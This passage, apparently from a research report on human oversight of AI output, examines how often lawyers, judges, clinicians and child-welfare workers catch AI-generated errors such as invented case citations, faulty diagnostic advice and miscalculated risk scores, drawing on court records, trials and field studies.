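Self-represented people account for an even larger share in Canada. *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) is based on a search of published decisions for the phrases judges use when they cannot find a case. Between 1 January 2024 and 10 March 2026, courts and tribunals flagged at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 decisions, 87 of which concerned people representing themselves. Of the 111 decisions, 7 were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. The judges found or presumed that AI was responsible in 82 and left the source open in the rest. Macintosh Zheng, a former litigator, is building a citation checker and so has an interest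 in the problem looking large, but he explains his method and his figures are a minimum. In 54 of the decisions, the judge mentioned invented cases without identifying them.

British figures are smaller and depend on which cases are included. The tracker kept by barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), journalists at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism read published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one of these, a $21 million High Court dispute, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented.

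Professionals sometimes use AI-generated citations without checking them. In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing people before it for two years, after she had used AI to draft submissions full of errors. She conceded that she had not sufficiently checked the case law. The judges called this an "understatement" and concluded that she had not checked some of the references at all, according to The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026). A quick search of the court's free database would have exposed many of the errors.

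### From known cases to a catch rate

Each entry in these collections records an invented citation that someone filed, either without checking it or after a check failed to catch it. An opponent or a judge then noticed it, and a court wrote about it. The collections omit drafts that a lawyer corrected before filing and invented citations that nobody noticed. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI.

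Without those numbers, the same count is consistent with almost any level of diligence. Suppose that opponents and judges expose half of all filings with an invented citation, and that a database records 600 such filings by lawyers, close to the American figure.

| | Diligent profession | Careless profession |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts containing an invented citation | 120,000 | 1,500 |
| Drafts the lawyer corrects before filing | 118,800 | 300 |
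| Drafts filed with the invention in them | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Filings that end up in the database | 600 | 600 |
| Catch rate of the lawyer's own check | 99% | 20% |

If opponents and judges expose a tenth of faulty filings instead of half, the same 600 entries represent 6,000 faulty filings instead of 1,200. Charlotin suspected that there were many more cases than he had found, according to MPR News (2025). A rising count is also ambiguous, because lawyers may be using AI more or checking it less, or judges may have learned what to look for.

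Some of the errors that judges notice are more likely to be recorded than others. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), at the start of June 2026 Charlotin's database held about 720 American federal cases and 340 from state courts, while the legal database Lexis had put warning notices on 673 federal decisions and 216 from states and territories. State courts hear far more cases than federal courts, so the federal majority probably reflects which decisions get published and found more than where lawyers are careless.

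The company LawDistrict classed 53% of 3,609 recorded errors as invented cases, 26% as misdescriptions of real cases and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). An invented case can be caught by searching for its name, but catching a misdescribed one requires reading the case and understanding the argument. Misdescriptions therefore probably make up a larger share of the errors in actual filings than of those recorded.

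Error rates for the tools would help fill in the top row of the table, but the known measurements are old. In a 2025 article cited by the UNC Law Library, Varun Magesh and colleagues found that AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though the tools retrieve real documents before answering. Their tests also covered GPT-4, a model OpenAI first released in 2023, and companies have since replaced much of the technology. Today's rates may be far lower, but they are not zero. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a tool from the publisher of Westlaw, a federal appeals court warned that the risk of hallucination remains with products from trusted legal suppliers.

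A low error rate per answer can still lead to many faulty filings. If a lawyer puts ten answers into a brief without checking them, and each independently has a 17% chance of containing an error, the brief has an 84% chance of containing at least one. At 1% per answer, the chance is still nearly 10%.

The record shows that the Kansas lawyers were not an isolated case, which is evidence against a strong form of the barrier view. It doesn't establish that lawyers usually leave AI-generated citations unchecked, because a profession that caught 99% of invented citations could still have produced the same list of cases.

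### When the judge signs too

The databases contain the cases where later checks in court worked, which makes those checks look strong. In a few cases the checks failed, and the errors took on the force of a court order.

Nimat Shahid asked a Georgia court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before serving the papers by public notice. In response, the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, cited seven cases, none of which seems to exist. The trial judge denied Shahid's request in an order that cited two of the seven and that Lynch had apparently written. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare such orders.

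On appeal, Shahid's side pointed out that the order cited invented cases. Lynch's brief did not address this. Of its 15 citations, 11 were invented or irrelevant, including an invented one supporting a demand for attorney's fees. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Judge Watkins cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the rules allowed. The court made no finding on who or what had put the invented cases into the order, and it could only speculate that AI had written Lynch's brief.

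The error nearly stood because the trial judge had signed the order. Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that a trial judge followed the law if the person appealing supplies no transcript of the hearing, and this case had none. Shahid overcame the presumption only because someone had looked up the two cases. She won a new hearing about 20 months after her petition.

A similar failure occurred in a murder case, where Georgia prosecutor Deborah Leslie used AI to draft an order denying Hannah Payne a new trial, and the trial court used the draft. ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports that the state's supreme court noticed the faulty citations on appeal and suspended Leslie. In both Georgia cases, a judge seems to have trusted that a lawyer had already checked the draft, much as LoDuca trusted Schwartz.

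Judges' own offices have also introduced errors. Two federal judges withdrew faulty rulings in 2025, and Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, publicly called them to account. One ruling temporarily blocked Mississippi's restrictions on teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion in public schools. It cited a nonexistent appeal decision, named the wrong parties, quoted invented passages of the legislation and attributed sworn statements to fictitious people. The trial court called the errors "clerical", but explained that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool and that the draft should never have gone onto the public record.

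Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled a later injunction in the same case and ordered a different judge to take over, saying that an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings. An Oklahoma state judge has also admitted that he used ChatGPT for research and issued an order citing two cases that do not exist.

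The Mississippi order took effect when the judge issued it, without prior review by an opponent or a second court, whereas a lawyer's brief changes nothing until a judge accepts it. The parties could still read the order and object, but only after it was in force.

It is even less certain how often judges do this than how often lawyers file invented cases. Charlotin's database lists judges among the people who used AI, including one in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh in January 2026. But a party who suspects the judge has to accuse the person deciding the case, and presumably some keep quiet.

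### Reports and police intelligence

Outside court, there may be no opponent with a reason to check every reference. In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for an Australian government department for about A$440,000. The report included made-up quotations from a federal judge and cited academic papers that did not exist, according to the newsletter dustincoledata. Deloitte admitted using AI and refunded part of the fee, according to press reports quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

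According to the same newsletter, two other large firms also withdrew reports. EY reportedly withdrew one in May 2026 after 16 of its 27 citations turned out to be invented, misattributed or broken, and KPMG reportedly withdrew one in June after an outside analysis could confirm only 5 of its 45 citations. A newsletter is weak evidence for such exact figures. If the figures are roughly right, reviewers at two firms that audit other companies missed errors in most of a report's citations.

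West Midlands Police, in England, included an AI error in advice about public safety. In late 2025 the force supported barring fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham. Its intelligence report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Chief Constable Craig Guildford first told MPs that the mistake came from an internet search, but corrected himself in January 2026, saying that Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, had produced it.

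The consequences in these examples depended on how people had used the document before someone found the error. The judge in Mata had not based a ruling on the invented cases, so the court lost time and the lawyers lost money and reputation. Deloitte's client could get a corrected report and a refund. The Maccabi supporters had already missed the match, which no correction could undo. But the invented fixture was one of several inaccuracies in the case for the ban, and the local safety group might have reached the same decision without it.

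All these systems had the same low formal autonomy, but the harm varied with the authority of the person who accepted the output and whether anyone could still reverse the decision.

### What a random audit would settle

A court system could replace much of this guesswork by auditing filings at random. Auditors would take a sample of lawyers' filings from a given month, whether or not anyone had complained, and record whether each cited decision exists, contains the quoted words and supports the argument. Software can do most of the first two checks, with a person confirming any decision or quotation that appears to be invented, but the third needs a lawyer.

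A sample of 3,000 filings would be enough for a useful estimate. If 30 of them contained an invented case, the true share would probably be between 0.7% and 1.4%. Auditors could then check how many of the 30 an opponent or the judge had noticed. If six were noticed, the catch rate after filing would be about 20%, but with so few cases it could be anywhere from 8% to 39%, so a larger sample would be worth the money. Auditors should also run the same test on filings from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, because lawyers miscited cases before they had AI.

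Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports two other proposals, which would yield less. Oliver Roberts wants American courts to report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would make the count of detected cases more complete, particularly for courts whose decisions are hard to find, but it would add no information about undetected ones. Shay Elbaum would require people to attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. That would force many of them to look for the case, a check they now skip, though when LoDuca and Schwartz were ordered to attach copies of their cases, they attached ones ChatGPT had made up.

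An audit of court filings can show how many errors lawyers missed but not how many they caught, because lawyers correct those before filing. Measuring the share they catch would require the cooperation of law firms, which could save the AI drafts and compare them with the final filings, or plant invented citations in the drafts and count how many the lawyers catch.

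## Do clinicians catch wrong AI suggestions?

Medical researchers have planted errors in AI advice to see how often doctors catch them. Checking this advice is harder for a doctor than checking a citation is for a lawyer, because no database lists the right diagnosis for a particular patient. Doctors have to compare the advice with the patient's history, the test results and their own medical knowledge.

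### Diagnosis with faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of this kind that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written patient cases. The physicians could use ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, read recommendations from GPT-4o, a model then behind ChatGPT. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and put errors into three of the six for the other half. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

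Three other physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. Participants with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

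Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained an error. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without an error, the physicians given faulty advice must have got the first diagnosis right about 62% of the time on the other three (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). So they overcame the wrong suggestion, or never looked at it, more often than not.

The comparison may also overstate the harm. The control group had correct advice on every case, so the gap between the groups combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. Even a physician who ignored a faulty recommendation would have gone without that help. A third group working without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects. Other experiments suggest that some of the harm is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals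 in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy well below the baseline. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, report that advice from a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points in a randomised study of 457 clinicians. Showing the clinicians an image-based explanation of the AI's answer did not significantly protect them.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that the effect comes from wrong information, whatever its source. A confident colleague might have misled the physicians just as much. The trial cannot rule this out, because all the planted errors came from ChatGPT. To test it, researchers would have to tell some participants that the same wrong advice came from a human specialist. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc varied the stated source of their teacher ratings in this way, and it made no significant difference.

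The objection is a good one against the label "automation bias", but the wrong diagnosis gets through either way. A faulty system that advises every doctor in a hospital also affects more patients than one mistaken colleague does. The objection matters most when choosing a remedy. If any plausible wrong answer has this effect, having doctors write down their own diagnosis first may help more than teaching them how language models fail. The trial did not test the value of AI training, because every participant had taken the course.

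### Replies to patients and readings of scans

Answering messages is more routine work than diagnosis. Many American patients send their doctors questions through an online portal, and in more than 100 health systems generative AI now helps staff handle these messages. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four drafts contained a serious error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a mistyped drug name, out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

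PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians missed, on average, about two thirds of the faulty AI drafts. Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the physicians, and only one physician addressed all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least another 20% edited the draft but left the error in. These physicians had evidently read some of the draft, so they reviewed it but missed the error. Some of those who changed nothing may also have read every line. Afterwards, 90% of the participants said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

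Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians' attention dropped because most of the drafts were fine. In their simulation, 22% of drafts were faulty. If real drafts are faulty less often, attention could drop further, although doctors might be more careful with real patients.

An earlier experiment found that even specialists deferred strongly to AI suggestions. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The system was simulated, and the researchers made 12 of its 40 suggestions wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

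The simulated system made 12 errors in 40 suggestions, so it was right 70% of the time. Weighting the radiologists' results in the same proportion gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced and 71% for the very experienced. Inexperienced readers would have done better by copying every suggestion, and very experienced ones gained almost nothing from their own judgement. But both groups gave a wrong rating about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was right, so they were not simply copying. This fits the selective-deference view better than the rubber-stamp view.

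The drop in accuracy comes from comparing mammograms shown with correct AI suggestions to different mammograms shown with incorrect ones. It does not show how accurately the radiologists would have rated the same images without AI. Some of the wrong ratings would only have sent a healthy woman for more tests, rather than missed a cancer.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 68 participants (59 nurses and 9 physicians) each judged 21 fictional cases, and the AI's recommendation was deliberately wrong in 11 of them. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. On average they reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, so some of them seem to have accepted advice they doubted. The participants came from a paid online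 panel, nobody verified their credentials, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

People in this experiment were three times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice. When errors are rare, most rejections would still be mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 suggestions were wrong, clinicians rejecting advice at these rates would stop 25 of them but also turn down about 156 correct ones, so roughly six in seven rejections would be mistaken. Participants also scored points for judging the AI correctly and learned after each case whether it had been right, which few clinicians find out that quickly at work.

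### Drafts and notes in daily use

At work, clinicians leave much of what AI writes unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the activity logs of 75 staff at a large New York City health system between October 2023 and August 2024. Staff used 19.4% of the replies AI drafted for them. Usage rose from 12% to 20%, particularly among physicians, after the health system refined the prompts.

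This suggests that staff don't send whatever the software writes, and it limits how many wrong drafts can reach a patient. But it isn't evidence that staff spotted the wrong ones. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so many drafts probably went unused because no reply was needed. Staff who use a draft could still miss errors as often as Biro's physicians did. If staff were as likely to use a faulty draft as a correct one, and missed two thirds of the errors in the drafts they used, about 13% of all faulty drafts would reach patients.

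Human review seems to work better for clinical notes. In *For the record*, a review of software that listens to a consultation and writes the note, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) say that human review makes "a meaningful difference". They cite a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

The figures are the shares of notes with at least one such error, and come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). Physicians at two American health organisations dictated the 217 notes in 2016, and two groups of people worked on them in turn. Zhou and colleagues compared each version of the notes with the original recordings.

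| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Such errors in all 217 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight from the speech-recognition software | 63.6% | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist edited it | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the physician reviewed and signed it | 7.8% | 21 |

Transcriptionists corrected most of the errors, and physicians then cut the remaining ones by about half. Physicians may have caught a smaller share partly because they had less to check the notes against. A transcriptionist can replay the recording, whereas a physician relies mainly on memory, and physicians signed notes a median of about 23 hours after getting them back.

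Some physicians probably signed without reading. When transcriptionists cannot make out a word, they leave a gap marked with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still had such gaps, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. These gaps test physicians' review much as planted errors would, but they are far easier to see. The newer software that O'Kane and colleagues describe sends its draft to the clinician with no transcriptionist in between. The 7.8% is therefore a poor predictor of how many serious errors will remain in AI-written notes.

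Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors copy AI advice into their notes. At two hospitals in western China, a chatbot called PreA interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then gave the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. If specialists were copying the reports, their notes on PreA patients should have differed from those on the other patients. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, with an F1 score of 0.57 (1 is perfect). Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" against direct adoption.

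The PreA trial is decent evidence that the chatbot did not change specialists' decisions on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many wrong suggestions they stopped, because nobody planted any or counted the ones that occurred naturally. When a chatbot suggests what the specialist would have written anyway, the note looks the same whether the specialist copied it or not. PreA's reports substantially agreed with the specialists' diagnoses in 66.7% of cases and rarely contradicted them; in most of the rest, the specialist had left that part of the note blank. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on each report. Of the 72 who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features, so those 63 were paying attention to the suggestions.

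The closest thing to a measure of how often clinicians catch wrong AI suggestions in everyday practice comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. The clinics are staffed mainly by clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe independently but are not physicians. From early 2024, they could press a button in the patient's record to get comments from GPT-4o. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit by trained physicians of 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024.

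The reviewers judged that the AI had made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 consultations (7.8%). The clinical officers seemed to have adopted 25 of these recommendations fully and 42 partly, and had not acted on the other 48. The catch rate was therefore 42%, or 78% if partial adoption counts as a catch. By the same team's count, the officers acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice.

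The officers changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of the consultations. They ignored most of what it wrote, yet accepted more than half of the harmful recommendations, at least in part. Low use of AI advice, as in New York, therefore does not guarantee that clinicians will catch most harmful suggestions.

Part of this imbalance may arise because officers could "adopt" some wrong advice by leaving their plan alone, whereas following helpful advice usually meant changing something. Agweyu and colleagues later re-examined the cases that reviewers had flagged as major concerns. Many were judgement calls, and most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already entered. In such cases, the AI failed to correct the officer's mistake rather than introducing one that the officer accepted.

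### Why the results differ

Most of these studies allow at least a rough estimate of the share of wrong suggestions that clinicians stopped.

| Who checked | What was wrong | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch, in Sánchez) | Ratings of mammograms | 20% |
| Primary care physicians (Biro, in PcMED Project) | Replies to patients | About 33% |
| Kenyan clinical officers (Agweyu and colleagues) | Advice during real consultations | 42%, or 78% counting partial adoption as caught |
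| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch, in Sánchez) | Ratings of mammograms | 46% |
| Physicians signing notes (Zhou and colleagues) | Errors that transcriptionists had left | About 49% |
| Nurses and physicians (Choudhury and colleagues) | Recommendations in written cases | 50% |
| Physicians trained in AI (Qazi and colleagues) | Diagnoses in written cases | About 62% |

The rows measure slightly different things. Clinicians had to reach the right answer in Dratsch and Qazi, but only had to reject the wrong one in Choudhury. Nearly all the estimates still fall between the 8% of errors caught by the careless office in the earlier example and the 72% caught by the careful one. Clinicians catch many wrong suggestions, which is evidence against the strong form of the rubber-stamp view, but far too few for a hospital to rely on them to stop errors.

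Differences in how plausible the errors looked probably explain some of the spread. Speech-recognition software in 2016 could turn a "serial" examination into a "cereal" one, and a reader needs no medical knowledge to notice the mistake. A fluent paragraph about stomach viruses, sent to the parent of a vomiting child, reads like good advice even when it is wrong. No one has rated the errors in these studies on a common scale of plausibility, so its effect is hard to separate from the other differences between the studies. The tests of chatbot advice in Pakistan and Kenya used GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced. Those models may well make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

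Physicians in this experiment missed an omission only slightly more often than errors that were visible on the page. To catch the reply about the stomach bug, they had to think of ketoacidosis without a prompt, and only 5 of the 20 did. At least 13 of the 20 also missed the mistyped drug name and the outdated vaccine advice, which were both in the text. Omissions should be especially difficult to catch, because the reader has to notice that something is absent, but a single example of each error can't settle whether they are.

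Omissions in AI-written notes matter partly because they are common. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which 1.47% of note sentences were invented, while 3.45% of transcript sentences contained information the note wrongly omitted. Raters judged that 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions could cause major harm. Potentially harmful inventions therefore made up about 0.65% of note sentences, and potentially harmful omissions affected about 0.58% of transcript sentences. Since a transcript is normally longer than its note, dangerous omissions could outnumber dangerous inventions.

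Expertise helps clinicians catch wrong AI suggestions. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong ratings more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. People defer more when an answer is hard to verify, which may be why specialists, who can verify more, defer less. But experts' confidence can also make them ignore good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The benefit of expertise would also shrink if doctors lost skill by relying on AI.

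Simulations could overstate how often clinicians catch wrong suggestions, because participants are there to look at every item and see far more errors than they would at work, which gives them good reason to stay alert. More than half of the recommendations in Choudhury's experiment were wrong, whereas 7.8% of consultations in Kenya had potentially harmful advice. Simulations could also understate it, because a doctor in a real clinic can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, and nobody gets hurt if a participant in a simulation is careless. The strict Kenyan figure of 42% lies within the range from the experiments, which is mildly reassuring about them, but it comes from one clinic network using one AI system.

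### From accepted errors to harmed patients

An accepted error may do no damage, because the patient may recover anyway or a pharmacist may query the prescription. Agweyu and colleagues followed up the harmful recommendations and found no resulting adverse outcomes for patients.

The same group then tested a newer version of the system in a randomised trial at the same clinics, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). This version commented automatically and marked its concerns green, yellow or red. Between April and July 2025, the trial enrolled 9,691 patients, who were treated by 103 clinical officers, 52 with the AI and 51 without it. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment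 failed for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were somewhat lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the result is also compatible with no effect.

A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the AI's outputs that came with a red alert and rated only 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified. Because so few of the outputs were bad, most of the unjustified decisions were probably failures to follow good advice fully. Too little deference may have been a bigger problem in these clinics than too much.

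The trial was too small to detect rare disasters. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. If the officers with the AI had adopted harmful advice, at least partly, as often as in 2024, they would have done so for about 214 of the 4,693 patients analysed in their group. If one in a hundred of those 214 patients had been hospitalised or died as a result, there would have been about two extra cases. In the trial, 14 patients with the AI and 17 without it were hospitalised or died, so a change of two could not have been distinguished from chance. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

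A trial of that size is possible. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by standard double reading. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds and include some that the earlier reading missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so the AI group did no worse.

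This is compatible with Dratsch's results, because radiologists may follow most wrong suggestions and still do well with a system that is seldom wrong. But the published detection and interval-cancer rates do not show how often the radiologists overruled a mistaken AI reading, or therefore how much of the success was due to the human check.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 safety reports about medical devices that use machine learning, in which 16% of the reports described actual harm. This doesn't establish how often the devices cause harm, because nobody knows how often clinicians used them without incident. The reports also rarely separate the AI's contribution from that of the hardware or the user. Research on language models has so far done little to fill these gaps. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite a 2026 review that found 4,609 studies of such models in clinical medicine.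 Of these, 1,048 used data from real patients, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

To settle whether clinicians catch wrong suggestions, a study would have to track individual suggestions through to patient outcomes. Clinicians would record their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, and the system would store the advice and the final decision. An independent panel or a later test result would establish which of these were correct, and researchers would then follow the patient for some weeks. Most existing studies do not record the first diagnosis, which would show whether the advice had led the clinician into a mistake or had only failed to correct one. Neither the Kenyan audit nor the trial in Pakistan could fully establish this.

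Measuring the catch rate for the most serious errors would require a sample on the scale of MASAI. If one suggestion in 1,000 could kill or permanently disable a patient, 100,000 consultations would contain about 100 such suggestions. If clinicians caught half of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. Reviewers would have to warn the clinic immediately about any dangerous error that clinicians missed, so they would need to read the records within hours.

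## Do officials and insurers depart from risk scores?

A risk score is harder to check than a citation or a diagnosis because it forecasts something that hasn't happened yet. If a child with a low score later comes to harm, the score may still have been sound, since a low risk is not zero. But officials can compare the score with what else they know about the case, and researchers can then see whether officials still follow the score when the two conflict.

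### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

Allegheny County relies on its staff's discretion to keep its child-neglect tool safe, and it tested that discretion by accident. From August 2016, workers on the county's child-welfare hotline saw a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The score summarised county records on the family, such as earlier child-welfare investigations and contact with the courts. The worker then decided whether to send an investigator. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the screen labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

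A software fault made some database queries return zero, so the calculation could miss parts of a family's history that were still in the records. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later recalculated what the scores should have been. Their paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, covers 11,802 referrals in which the worker had a choice, and leaves out those that the county had to investigate by law, such as reports of sexual abuse.

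Researchers compared calls for which workers had seen similar scores. Workers who simply followed those scores would have investigated the same share of calls whether the scores were right or wrong.

| What the screen showed | What it should have shown | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 | The same or a lower score | About 30% |
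| The mandatory label | All calls with the label, right or wrong | 66% |
| The mandatory label | No label | 57% |

Workers did well when the displayed score was too low. They were about equally likely to investigate calls that should have carried the mandatory label regardless of what the screen showed, even when the score was more than 12 points too low.

They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They closed 43% of the calls with a mistaken label, close to the 42% of harmful suggestions that the Kenyan clinical officers stopped. But they also closed 34% of all labelled calls, so they would probably have closed most of that 43% even if the labels had been correct. Only the difference of about nine percentage points suggests that they could tell a mistaken label from a correct one. For scores below the top ones, they showed little sign of discounting overestimates.

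A "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model would have produced with the right data, and even with the right data the model can be mistaken about a child. Still, the visits that followed suggest that the workers chose well. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was an underestimate, compared with 15% of the others.

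The workers could hear the call and look up the family's records, which still contained the history the score had missed. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. They may never have noticed that any score was wrong, because someone who forms a view from the call and the records will depart from a bad score without recognising it as bad. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the fault if the screen had shown the data behind each score. But they might also have trusted that data and stopped opening the records.

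The workers did not ignore the tool either. Before the mandatory label existed, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for it. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such calls. This is the strongest field evidence for the barrier view, but the missing information was easy to find. A fault that also corrupted the records would have been much harder to correct.

### Using a score without following it

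*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field experiment in Colorado that tested whether a similar tool improved decisions. At one county's child-protection agency, teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The tool's score predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation. The trial randomly assigned families to have their score shown to the teams or not. It ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children.

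Consulting the score was voluntary, and workers faced no penalty for ignoring it. They recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had specified the six components in advance but not the index. They found no clear change in how often people reported the same children again.

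The teams did not investigate more families than before or shift towards those with high scores. The share they investigated hardly rose with the score in either group. This may be partly because the agency already knew many of the high-scoring families. In the previous year, it had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little. In their notes, teams with a score wrote more about family structure and recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills think that these teams did not have to search through old records and so could pay more attention to the new allegation.

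An auditor who measured only how closely decisions matched scores would have wrongly concluded that these teams ignored the tool. Low agreement doesn't show that people ignored a tool's advice, just as high acceptance doesn't show that they adopted it without review.

The score may also have corrected a racial disparity in the workers' decisions. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and with it the gap nearly disappeared. The sample included only about 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Grimon and Mills also estimate that investigating by score alone would have produced worse results than the teams did, but they had to model this because an algorithm-only group was legally and practically impossible. Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-leads the wider research programme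 that includes the study, developed the tool with colleagues.

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 team meetings about 207 reports of maltreatment in Douglas, another Colorado county. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score from 1 to 20. Teams spent an average of 12.15 minutes on each report, including about three minutes on the family's history and four and a half on the new report itself.

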